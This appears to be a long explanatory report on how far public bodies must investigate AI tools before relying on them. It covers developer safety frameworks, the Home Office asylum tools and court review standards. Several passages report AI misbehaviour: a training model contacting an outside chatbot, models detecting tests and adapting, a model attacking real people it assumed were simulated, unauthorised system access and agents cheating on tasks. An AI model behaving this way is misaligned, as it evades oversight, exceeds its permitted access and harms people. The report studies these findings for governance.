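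In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company should have to document its safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky something is. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities can emerge as models improve.

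OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it divides a model's development into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
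| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, software that blocks dangerous actions, monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | The model's own behaviour, blocking software, investigations of misuse |

The same article reports that on 20 September a model in training used a badly configured system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even a department that monitors its fraud model well needs someone with the authority and means to switch it off.

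Staged review could suit a public body too. The body could try a system on old files, then let a few staff use it on live cases with extra checks, and expand its use only if the results at each stage were good enough.

### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models for short periods, such as the ten working days METR had with Opus 5.5. In 2026 some evaluators were given much more access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to make the changes they had discussed to the public version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

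Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic argues that evaluators need this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

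Critics doubt that this makes METR independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit. These concerns justify caution about METR's conclusions, but the access still matters. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a security incident that its own search had missed.

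OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November and announced them in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

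Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

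Independent access of this kind would have helped South Wales Police, who had no outsider able to examine NEC's training data. But the work these four organisations have announced covers subversion, training and monitoring, and does not cover errors in benefit decisions. Departments that use the same model could jointly ask its developer for similar access to study those errors.

### What California and the EU can enforce

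Some of these commitments are now law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach of these duties.

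OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so its promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks is enforceable in principle, though OpenAI largely decides which risks are acceptable. It can also change the framework if it publishes material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. Its Preparedness Framework sometimes promises more than the law requires, and California probably can't enforce those extra promises. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, so SB 53 would not clearly oblige it to keep its four assessors. OpenAI has supported two California bills that would create a system for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors.

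The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Act does not let a person who is refused a benefit claim damages from the model's developer.

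These laws can change what developers examine. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, notes that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU code covers manipulation, and OpenAI's new framework includes it as one of four risks. However, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring to work better than tests before release. Legislators could presumably add unfair official decisions in the same way, but neither law does so now.

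### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

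A model's ability to suspect that it is being tested matters most when the test result is good. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases, it misbehaves in about two of the other 40, and the tester measures a rate of 0.2%. In real use, if the model rarely suspects a test, the rate could be close to 5%, about 25 times as high.

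A clean result would also be weaker evidence if fewer cases were informative. If nothing goes wrong in 1,000 informative cases, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. With only 40 informative cases, that upper limit rises to about 7%.

AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affects behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. An automated judge found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI has noticed the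 same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the AISI cybersecurity test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

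A model's ability to detect tests is probably a smaller problem for a deployer measuring errors in summaries. A model that drops a medical condition from a summary usually does so by mistake, and detecting a test isn't enough to prevent that. Real past files, run through the same system that staff will use, also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial exercise would. The problem is more serious with an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, because it may take shortcuts when nothing indicates that its work is being checked.

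The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public comparison of such agents by the security company Gray Swan, reported cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across models. These rates do not predict how often an agent would cheat in a benefits office, because its tasks would differ from Gray Swan's and some models may have recognised the tests. But a department that wants an agent to check 50 documents and report on each now has a specific reason to find out whether the agent opens all 50.

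### How the developers' standards compare with the duty to inquire

| | Developer's release standard | Deployer's duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|
| Whose question is it? | The developer's: can we release this model? | The official's: do we know enough to make this decision? |
| Which harms count? | Mainly catastrophes, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Whatever matters to the decision, including a mistake that affects one person |
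| What evidence is needed? | The most the model can do, how it behaves, and how well the safeguards work | Error rates in this use, differences between groups, and how many errors staff catch |
| Who reviews it? | Company leaders and boards, evaluators they choose, some regulators | The public body, and a court if someone challenges it |
| Who can sue? | California's Attorney General under SB 53; the European Commission can impose fines | A person with a sufficient interest in the decision, through judicial review |

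The second row explains most of the others. A language model that produced the same false debts as Robodebt would not obviously reach any tier in OpenAI's framework, despite the enormous total owed. The harm came from hundreds of thousands of separate demands over four years, which are hard to call a single incident, and it involved no weapon, cyberattack, manipulation campaign or loss of control.

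Developers also have more discretion than public bodies. A developer mostly sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, whereas a judge can review a public body's decision to stop investigating.

### A model that passes and still fails claimants

Suppose a department wants a model to summarise claims for disability benefit. The developer has tested the model for all four of OpenAI's risks, found that it stays in the lowest tiers, and released it. The department then tries it on 1,000 old claims, 200 of them from people who write in poor English. The model leaves out an important medical condition when summarising 20 of those 200 claims (10%) and 16 of the other 800 (2%).

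The developer has not broken its framework, because it never promised to measure omissions in benefit files. Its weapons and cybersecurity tests would not have revealed them either. If the department relied on the release decision alone, it would not know that it was about to disadvantage people who write in poor English.

A weak model may even pass more easily than a good one. A model that often misreads medical reports is unsuitable for disability claims, but the same errors make it unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, so it would stay in the lowest tier. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks, but it might summarise those claims very well.

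Updates create a similar gap. OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to revise the safety reports on its most capable models, but it considers a revision unnecessary if, for instance, a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The department could therefore see more omissions after a small update without warning from a new safety report.

### Risks that only a developer can test

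A department could not run most of the developer's tests, and should not attempt some of them. Testing whether a model helps people make weapons requires specialist staff and strict security. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk without access to classified information. Customers also usually can't inspect a model's internal activity or earlier versions of it from training.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had already found four, all in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated but were accidentally connected to the internet. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. A department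 with a few hundred test files would have had almost no chance of discovering such a rare problem.

For risks like these, relying on the developer and its outside evaluators is probably a reasonable step under *Tameside*, provided that the department reads their findings. The department can also reduce how much it has to trust them by limiting what the model can access. A summarising tool that can read only one file, with no access to the internet or other systems, can do far less damage than an agent with access to the whole case database. AISI warns that newer models are becoming harder to monitor in several respects. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents this work in more detail. A department that gives an agent wide access therefore needs stronger evidence from the developer, as well as its own tests of how the agent handles claims.

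## The Home Office's asylum tools, 2025 and 2026

The Home Office tested its two asylum tools on its own cases, with its own staff, before giving them to every caseworker. It published the results. Lawyers and campaigners have since argued that the tests were too weak for decisions that can send someone back to persecution.

A caseworker must decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution, relying mainly on the claimant's interview and on information about conditions in their country. Each tool deals with one of these sources. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (the summary tool) condenses the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool (the search tool) is a chatbot that finds and summarises the Home Office's own notes on each country.

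Both tools write new text, so they can leave things out. Suppose a woman says late in her interview that the police came back to her family's house after she fled. If the summary leaves this out, a caseworker who relies on it may conclude that nobody is looking for her any more.

### The pilots of 2024

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published on 29 April 2025, compared caseworkers who had each tool with those who did not.

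| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes looking for country information |
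| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

These figures are uncertain because caseworkers recorded their own times and the Home Office chose offices for their availability rather than for how typical they were. It does not report assigning staff to the groups at random, so faster caseworkers may have been given the tools. It also said it needed a larger sample to judge whether the tools were worth their cost.

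### What the 9% and the 5% count

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The 9% therefore does not measure how many faulty summaries caseworkers relied on, or how many decisions went wrong. The Home Office did not publish how many summaries the specialists read, how serious the faults were, or how many of the faults were inventions and how many were omissions.

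The 5% figure for the search tool is the share of survey respondents who were not confident that the tool was accurate, which is two of the 39 people. Another 79% were confident. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody reported checking a sample of the tool's answers against the country notes. In the survey on the summary tool, about six of the 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

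The Home Office measured the quality of decisions by reviewing a sample from each group through Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. For each tool, reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. In the summary tool's pilot, none of their reasons for not upholding a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had made decisions neither better nor worse, but did not say how many decisions it had sampled.

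That conclusion is even weaker for the summary tool, because the caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved. The pilot therefore can't show how the faulty 9% would affect decisions if caseworkers saw them too, and the Home Office has not announced a similar check on every summary in live use.

The Home Office also looked for unequal effects. With the summary tool, outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups of caseworkers, but the Home Office admitted that the numbers were "too small to fully test for variation in outcome for all characteristics". It asked 11 caseworkers whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought so. Their answers are weak evidence, because the Los Angeles caseworkers tested with planted errors could not tell good chatbots from bad ones.

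### The case for a heightened duty

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson examined the tools in a joint legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, signed on 22 February 2026. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, commissioned the opinion and published it in March. The opinion is advice to a client and is not legally binding, and no court appears to have adopted its argument as of December 2026.

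The barristers start from the long-standing rule that courts examine asylum decisions with particular rigour, because a mistake can cost someone their life or freedom. They infer that the Home Office is under a "heightened" Tameside duty before it adopts tools like these. At paragraphs 144 and 145 they say it risks breaching that duty unless it:

- measures how often each tool produces inaccurate output
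- adequately assesses whether the tools make asylum decisions worse
- assesses the risk of bias and discrimination
- assesses whether alternatives would save time as effectively
- continues to monitor all of this after the rollout.

They ask why the Home Office doesn't instead rewrite its country notes with clearer headings or hire more caseworkers. They also suggest software that only indexes a transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. An index can miss a paragraph too, but the caseworker using it still reads the claimant's own words.

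On individual decisions, the barristers say that a caseworker must personally consider all the relevant evidence, and that it is not enough for a tool to have processed it. They accept that the caseworker can use the summary as an aid while still properly considering all the original material. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits something important, the decision may be irrational or rest on a mistake of fact. At paragraph 151, the barristers argue that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see what the AI produced.

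The opinion misses some of the evidence in the Home Office's favour. The barristers took the Calibre comparison to be a comparison of the two groups' outcomes, but the Home Office describes it as a comparison of quality checks. They also assumed that the search tool, like the summary tool, gives no references to its sources, but users in the pilot said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. Their criticism of the summary tool for lacking references is sound. Its designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubts a sentence in a summary has to search for its source in a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more.

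### The government's answer

In an answer to MPs in April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that AI does not decide claims and only gives officials information that helps them do so (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). In another answer a week later, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document.

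The government can also say that it evaluated both tools before full use. The search tool was available to all caseworkers from July 2025, about seven months after its pilot ended, and the summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. According to Norris, the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods. The Home Office completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots began. Caseworkers received training on the search tool, though Norris confirmed that the tool had no standard operating procedure.

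The answers show less about what the department learned between the pilot and the launch. When an MP asked on 10 April about error rates, Norris gave the figures from 2024. On 21 April he described the summary tool as "still in development and testing". It was in use six days later. On the day of the launch, he said, the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. An MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris repeated his general answer about human decision-makers and quality checks, but did not mention anyone screening the summaries, as specialists had in the pilot.

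Ministers say that the summary tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read the whole transcript. The barristers doubt that both can be true, because the time saved used to be spent on transcripts. But both may be true if caseworkers read the transcript once in full, then refresh their memory from the summary instead of rereading the transcript before writing the decision. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. The Home Office could settle the question by recording how long caseworkers spend on each transcript, and the barristers propose a similar audit trail.

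### What the checks of 2026 found

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. The Open Rights Group obtained the results during a six-month investigation and published them in October. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post, quotes the department's replies to information requests and gives the details. At the first review, 139 summaries passed and 45, or 22%, failed. Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review. Specialists had given 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of them failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

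The Open Rights Group concludes that error rates are higher in live use than in the pilot. That may be right, but the two checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if the reviewer considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a low score for factual consistency. A summary can therefore fail even if everything in it is true. It can also pass despite omitting one of the most important facts in the interview, because the form scores such omissions under "relevance", which can't cause a summary to fail. The 22% could overstate or understate the share of summaries that are dangerous.

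For asylum claims, the marking form gives too little priority to omissions. Specialists need to count these above all, because they are the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice.

Campaigners also object that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, that percentage compares the 203 summaries checked with an estimated 70,000 cases processed in those four months. The true share is unknown, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced and the tool was not in general use for most of April. The number checked matters more than the percentage. If the Home Office chose the 203 at random, they are enough to show that the overall failure rate is far from negligible. They are too few to compare nationalities, since a country that accounts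 for 3% of claims would contribute about six summaries.

Caseworkers could report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures in only 203 summaries, so most faulty summaries probably went unreported. Some caseworkers may have noticed a fault and relied on the transcript without reporting it, while others may not have noticed. The reports don't show which happened, and a department that took them as a full count of errors would badly misjudge its tool.

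There is even less evidence about the search tool. In April, Norris told MPs that specialist testing of it was continuing. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The Home Office's 2025 evaluation made recommendations for a wider rollout. The table compares them with what was public by early December 2026.

| The Home Office's recommendation | What is publicly known |
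|---|---|
| Fix the limitations found in the pilots before full rollout | No published account of which ones it fixed |
| Monitor accuracy, quality and use continuously in the early stages, and check for different effects on different kinds of case | Specialists checked 203 summaries; testing of the search tool stopped; no published results by nationality or type of claim |
| Carry out a full evaluation after deployment, on a larger scale | None published, and no plans for an independent audit |

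Norris had said in April that the department would publish updated equality assessments once both tools were in use. Illingworth reported in late October that it had not published them. Neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms, and the department said it was completing its records retrospectively. According to a June briefing from the Open Rights Group, the department also told MPs that it had not followed the AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots in doing so. The pilots ended before the government published the Playbook in February 2025, but both tools went into full use afterwards.

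Yvette Cooper promised as home secretary that AI would help caseworkers reach decisions quickly, according to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. The Open Rights Group found that the average number of initial decisions a month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures show that saving minutes in a pilot need not shorten the wait for a decision, though they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing, policy or the mix of cases may also have changed.

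### How the arguments might fare in court

The government starts with an advantage under *Tameside* because it did investigate. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, the public body decides how far to inquire, unless its choice is irrational. The Home Office ran pilots with comparison groups, had specialists read the summaries, and sampled decisions. The officials behind Robodebt did nothing comparable, and neither did South Wales Police before they began scanning crowds.

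The claimants' best argument would be that the Home Office tested one process and introduced another. If it concluded from the pilot that unscreened summaries do no harm, it made an error that an expert could explain in a sentence, much as the economist did in the legal aid case. But it may instead have accepted that some summaries would be wrong and relied on caseworkers to read the transcript. A court would need to see the internal papers to know which.

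The department may have relied on caseworkers to catch faults, but it is not known how many they catch. The instruction to read everything is a safeguard, and even the barristers see no problem with the individual decision if caseworkers follow it fully. But the studies with planted errors found that a wrong suggestion can mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The Home Office has published no test of whether a caseworker who reads both documents notices what the summary has left out.

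The Home Office's position has also become harder to defend since the launch. Before April 2026, it could point to a pilot in which specialists caught the faulty summaries. It has since found that between 15% and 22% of sampled live summaries failed, depending on the stage of review. A court would judge any decision to continue without further inquiry against those results. The Home Office might answer that it is improving the tool or that most failures were trivial, and either answer could succeed if supported by evidence.

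The word "heightened" is more doubtful. The 1987 case behind it, *Bugdaycay*, concerned decisions about particular asylum seekers. Applying the same rigour to a department's choice of software appears to be new, but it is plausible, because courts already review decisions more closely when more is at stake, and a flaw in the summary tool could affect thousands of claims. A claimant may not need the stricter test, though, because even under the ordinary one, the reliability of a tool that summarises the main evidence in an asylum claim is arguably too important to leave unmeasured.

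Of the five inquiries on the barristers' list, accuracy and its effect on decisions are central to whether using the tools makes sense. The comparison with alternatives is the weakest, because a rational department could choose a summary tool without first working out whether better headings would save as much time. In the American *State Farm* case, an agency lost partly because it had ignored an obvious alternative, but the *Tameside* cases impose no general duty to consider obvious alternatives.

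The public sector equality duty gives firmer support for bias testing. The Home Office knew that its pilot was too small, and *Bridges* requires a public body to take reasonable steps to fill such a gap, even during a trial. The barristers also cite research in which language models were less accurate about cultures that English-language texts describe poorly. The department already records each claimant's nationality, so it could compare error rates between nationalities without collecting new data. It did carry out equality assessments and compare some outcomes, which is more than the police had done in *Bridges*. The 2026 ruling on LGBT+ asylum seekers also suggests that it need not produce statistics for every group.

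Both sides can use *Balajigari* to argue about fairness. The Court of Appeal required the Home Office to tell applicants when it suspected them of dishonesty, so that they could respond. An asylum seeker is similarly well placed to notice that a summary has left out her most important point, and showing it to her would be easy. Turley confirmed in August that the department does not currently tell claimants specifically that it has used AI. The Home Office can reply that the evidence is the transcript, which the claimant is allowed to correct, and that a summary is only a working note. A court might well agree if it believed that caseworkers read the transcript.

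The barristers' opinion could help asylum seekers bring challenges, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. A claimant would still have the best chance if she could point to a concrete mistake, such as a refusal letter that ignores something she plainly said in her interview. Similar disputes may follow over other systems. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a second report for the Open Rights Group, describes AI that the Home Office is testing or using elsewhere in the immigration system, including to estimate the age of asylum seekers.

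### South Africa's automated grant checks

A South African case shows how a court may respond when automated checks affect the result more directly. The government pays adults with almost no income a small monthly grant called Social Relief of Distress. During the period at issue, the grant was 370 rand and the income limit was 624 rand a month. People applied online, and the social security agency automatically checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts.

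The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign #PayTheGrants argued that this process wrongly excluded people who were entitled to the money. Databases can be out of date, and money paid into a bank account is not always income. If a relative sent an applicant 700 rand for a funeral, the bank check could make her look too well off for that month's grant. Robodebt's income averaging had a similar flaw.

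In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in the campaigners' favour. It objected to the online-only application, the broad definition of income and the way the agency used the automated checks, among other things. The government sought leave to appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

The South African court was applying a constitutional right to social assistance, which has no direct equivalent in English law, so an English judge would probably not follow its reasoning closely. The Home Office's tools also leave the decision to a caseworker, whereas a failed bank check could lead to a refusal without an official weighing the evidence. That difference helps the Home Office only to the extent that its caseworkers actually consult the transcript.

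## How demanding the duty should be: the argument of 2025 and 2026

The barristers' joint opinion on the asylum tools, which the Open Rights Group published, argues for a "heightened" duty to inquire. Others asked in 2025 and 2026 whether public bodies should have to investigate AI more thoroughly than their other sources of information. Most of them agree that a department should know how reliable its software is, but they disagree about whether judges need a stricter test to make it find out. Some evidence suggests that getting hold of the facts is a bigger problem for claimants.

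### Craig and Huq on the rationality standard

The public lawyer Paul Craig wants a more demanding duty. His *Administrative law* (2025) has a chapter on automated decisions. According to Huq, Craig thinks public bodies should have to inquire further where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the rationality standard is enough. As an alternative, he suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

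Huq replied in December 2026 that judges can keep the existing standard. What an official needs to know depends on the decision. Once an authority relies substantially on an AI recommendation, the system's suitability and reliability may become central to whether the decision is rational. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, a decision made without central information is unlawful, so the authority would have to investigate more under the same test. How much more depends on the statute, and on how and how heavily the authority relies on the system.

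The table compares the two positions using three hypothetical departments that each use a fraud model to suspend benefit payments. The last column assumes that a stricter test would let the judge decide whether the inquiry was adequate, which is only one possible reading of Craig's suggestion. The table leaves out the equality duty.

| What the department did before launch | Rationality standard | Stricter test |
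|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's brochure | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| Measured precision on 500 old claims, but did not compare groups of claimants | Probably lawful | Could go either way |
| Measured precision, compared groups and tested whether staff catch errors | Lawful | Probably lawful |

The choice of test matters mainly in the middle row. In Britain, the equality duty already covers part of that row, because *Bridges* requires a public body to look for bias by race or sex. A stricter common-law duty would add the most protection for groups that equality law does not cover, such as self-employed people whose irregular income leads the model to make errors.

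According to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, the Supreme Court has recognised that the standard's intensity varies, which gives Huq some support. His approach also means that judges don't have to define AI, whereas a special rule for AI would probably not have covered Robodebt.

The weakness in Huq's approach is that it depends on how heavily officials rely on a system, which a department may not know. A department can sincerely say that a risk score is one factor among many while its staff follow the score almost every time. The experiments on automation bias suggest that staff may not notice this themselves. A department could find out by hiding the score from officials for a random half of high-scoring claims. If officials refuse 30% of these claims when they see the score and 12% when they don't, they rely on it heavily, regardless of their guidance.

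### What Lord Sales would have judges ask

Sales starts from a different rule, that an official must consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. At paragraph 40 of his November 2025 lecture, he lists four things judges should check that the human decision-maker has considered. Suppose a fraud model gives higher scores to claimants who have often changed address.

1. **The inputs.** They need an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision. The department would have to explain why moving house has anything to do with fraud.
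2. **Accuracy in live use.** The official needs to know how often the model's flags are currently correct.
3. **Factors outside the model.** A claimant may have moved three times to escape a violent partner. The model has no data on that, so the official has to decide how much it matters.
4. **Uncertainty about causes.** Investigators may have found more fraud among people who move often because they checked those people more often. Moving would then predict past investigations better than it predicts fraud.

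A caseworker can deal with the third point by reading the file, but she can deal with the other three only if her department has done the research and told her the results. A judge who used this list would therefore soon be examining what the department had investigated. The list doesn't include a minimum accuracy. Although Sales sits on the Supreme Court, the list comes from a lecture and isn't binding.

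### What a claimant can prove

In judicial review, judges rely on written evidence, seldom hear witnesses, and allow expert evidence only when they need it to decide an issue. Sales expects challenges to AI systems to make these limits harder to maintain. A claimant may need to see a supplier's code, which would mean restricting access to a small group sworn to confidentiality, and each side may want to cross-examine the other's expert. The judges in the legal aid case have already made expert evidence easier to introduce by saying it may be relevant when a claimant alleges a serious technical error.

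At paragraph 50, Sales raises the harder problem of whether a claimant must prove that the entire system is flawed. If an AI summary leaves out a woman's most important evidence, she can prove that omission, but she would need other people's files to prove a pattern. Sales suggests that, besides using the duty to inquire, judges could decide when the authority has to explain how its system works.

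He goes further at paragraph 56, arguing that where there are signs of a systemic problem, the authority should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case, because the authority has the information. He compares this with a 2023 case in which campaigners said that providing security for legal costs would end their claim. They lost the point because they had told the court nothing about supporters who might pay.

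A claimant would still need some sign of a problem before starting a claim. The failures the Home Office found in its own asylum summaries might be enough. But the Open Rights Group's investigation took six months, and a claimant must normally apply for judicial review within three. Sales therefore wants judges to extend the deadline more readily and to apply the duty of candour before a claim begins.

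Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, describes how hard it is to get information any other way. The Public Law Project asked for the criteria of a tool that the Home Office uses to pick out possible sham marriages for investigation. The Home Office refused, relying on an exemption for information that could prejudice immigration control or the prevention of crime, and two tribunals upheld the refusal. Britain's data protection regulator has not made up for this lack of access. In 2024–25 it issued two fines under the GDPR and no enforcement notices, while the German and Spanish regulators each issued more than 200 fines.

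Sinclair reports very few legal challenges to automated decisions in Britain over ten years. By 2025, a register described in Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* had recorded 55 tools used in administrative decisions. Sinclair lists several tools that worked poorly, including unreliable voice recognition software that led to students losing their visas, so the small number of challenges may not mean that most tools work well.

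She also expects irrationality arguments to succeed only rarely, but her doubts are mainly about challenges to the outcome of a decision. The duty to inquire concerns what the authority did before deciding. Judges are more comfortable reviewing that, although they apply the same deferential standard.

This suggests that a stricter standard would achieve little by itself. A claimant who has no figures will probably lose under both Craig's test and Huq's. If the department had to produce its figures or admit that it had none, she would often win even under the ordinary standard.

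Judges may also hesitate to rule against a system because the ruling could cast doubt on thousands of earlier decisions. Sales suggests that judges may need to design orders that give the authority time to fix a generally effective system without scrapping it. A judge who can make such an order might be more willing to find a breach.

### Caputo's audits

In the United States, Caputo proposes changing what judges look at. He argues that as government has become more technical, judges have found it harder to follow, and have often checked the procedure instead of the substance. In the 1980s, when the Supreme Court was deliberating on *Chevron*, a dispute about air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo's proposal has three parts:

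- **A dossier on each model and system.** The agency would record its purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which version it used. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the set of documents that a court examines when it reviews an agency's action.
- **A trigger for new process.** Some updates to a system amount to changing the rule it applies. The agency would have to treat those updates as rule changes.
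- **Deference to audit.** Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its system against set standards.

The second part deals with model updates that change whom a policy affects while its wording stays the same, which a deployer could easily miss. Suppose an agency investigates every claim that scores above 80. The old version of its model put 5% of claims above 80, and the new version puts 9% there. Among 100,000 claimants, 4,000 more now face an investigation. Under Caputo's proposal, the agency would probably have to justify this as a change to its rules. An update that only made the software run faster would need no new process.

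| | *State Farm* today | Caputo's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | The agency's record, which may contain little about the software | The record, including the dossier |
| The main question | Did the agency examine the relevant data and explain its choice? | Did the agency properly audit the system it used? |
| After an update | No specific test for software | Did the update in effect change the rule? |
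| What a good audit achieves | It is evidence that the agency acted rationally | The judge defers to the agency |

The judge would check which version of the model the agency had used, whether the audit covered that version and the agency's use of it, and whether the results met the standard. These checks are closer to what judges do well than understanding a model from scratch in every case, as they must now.

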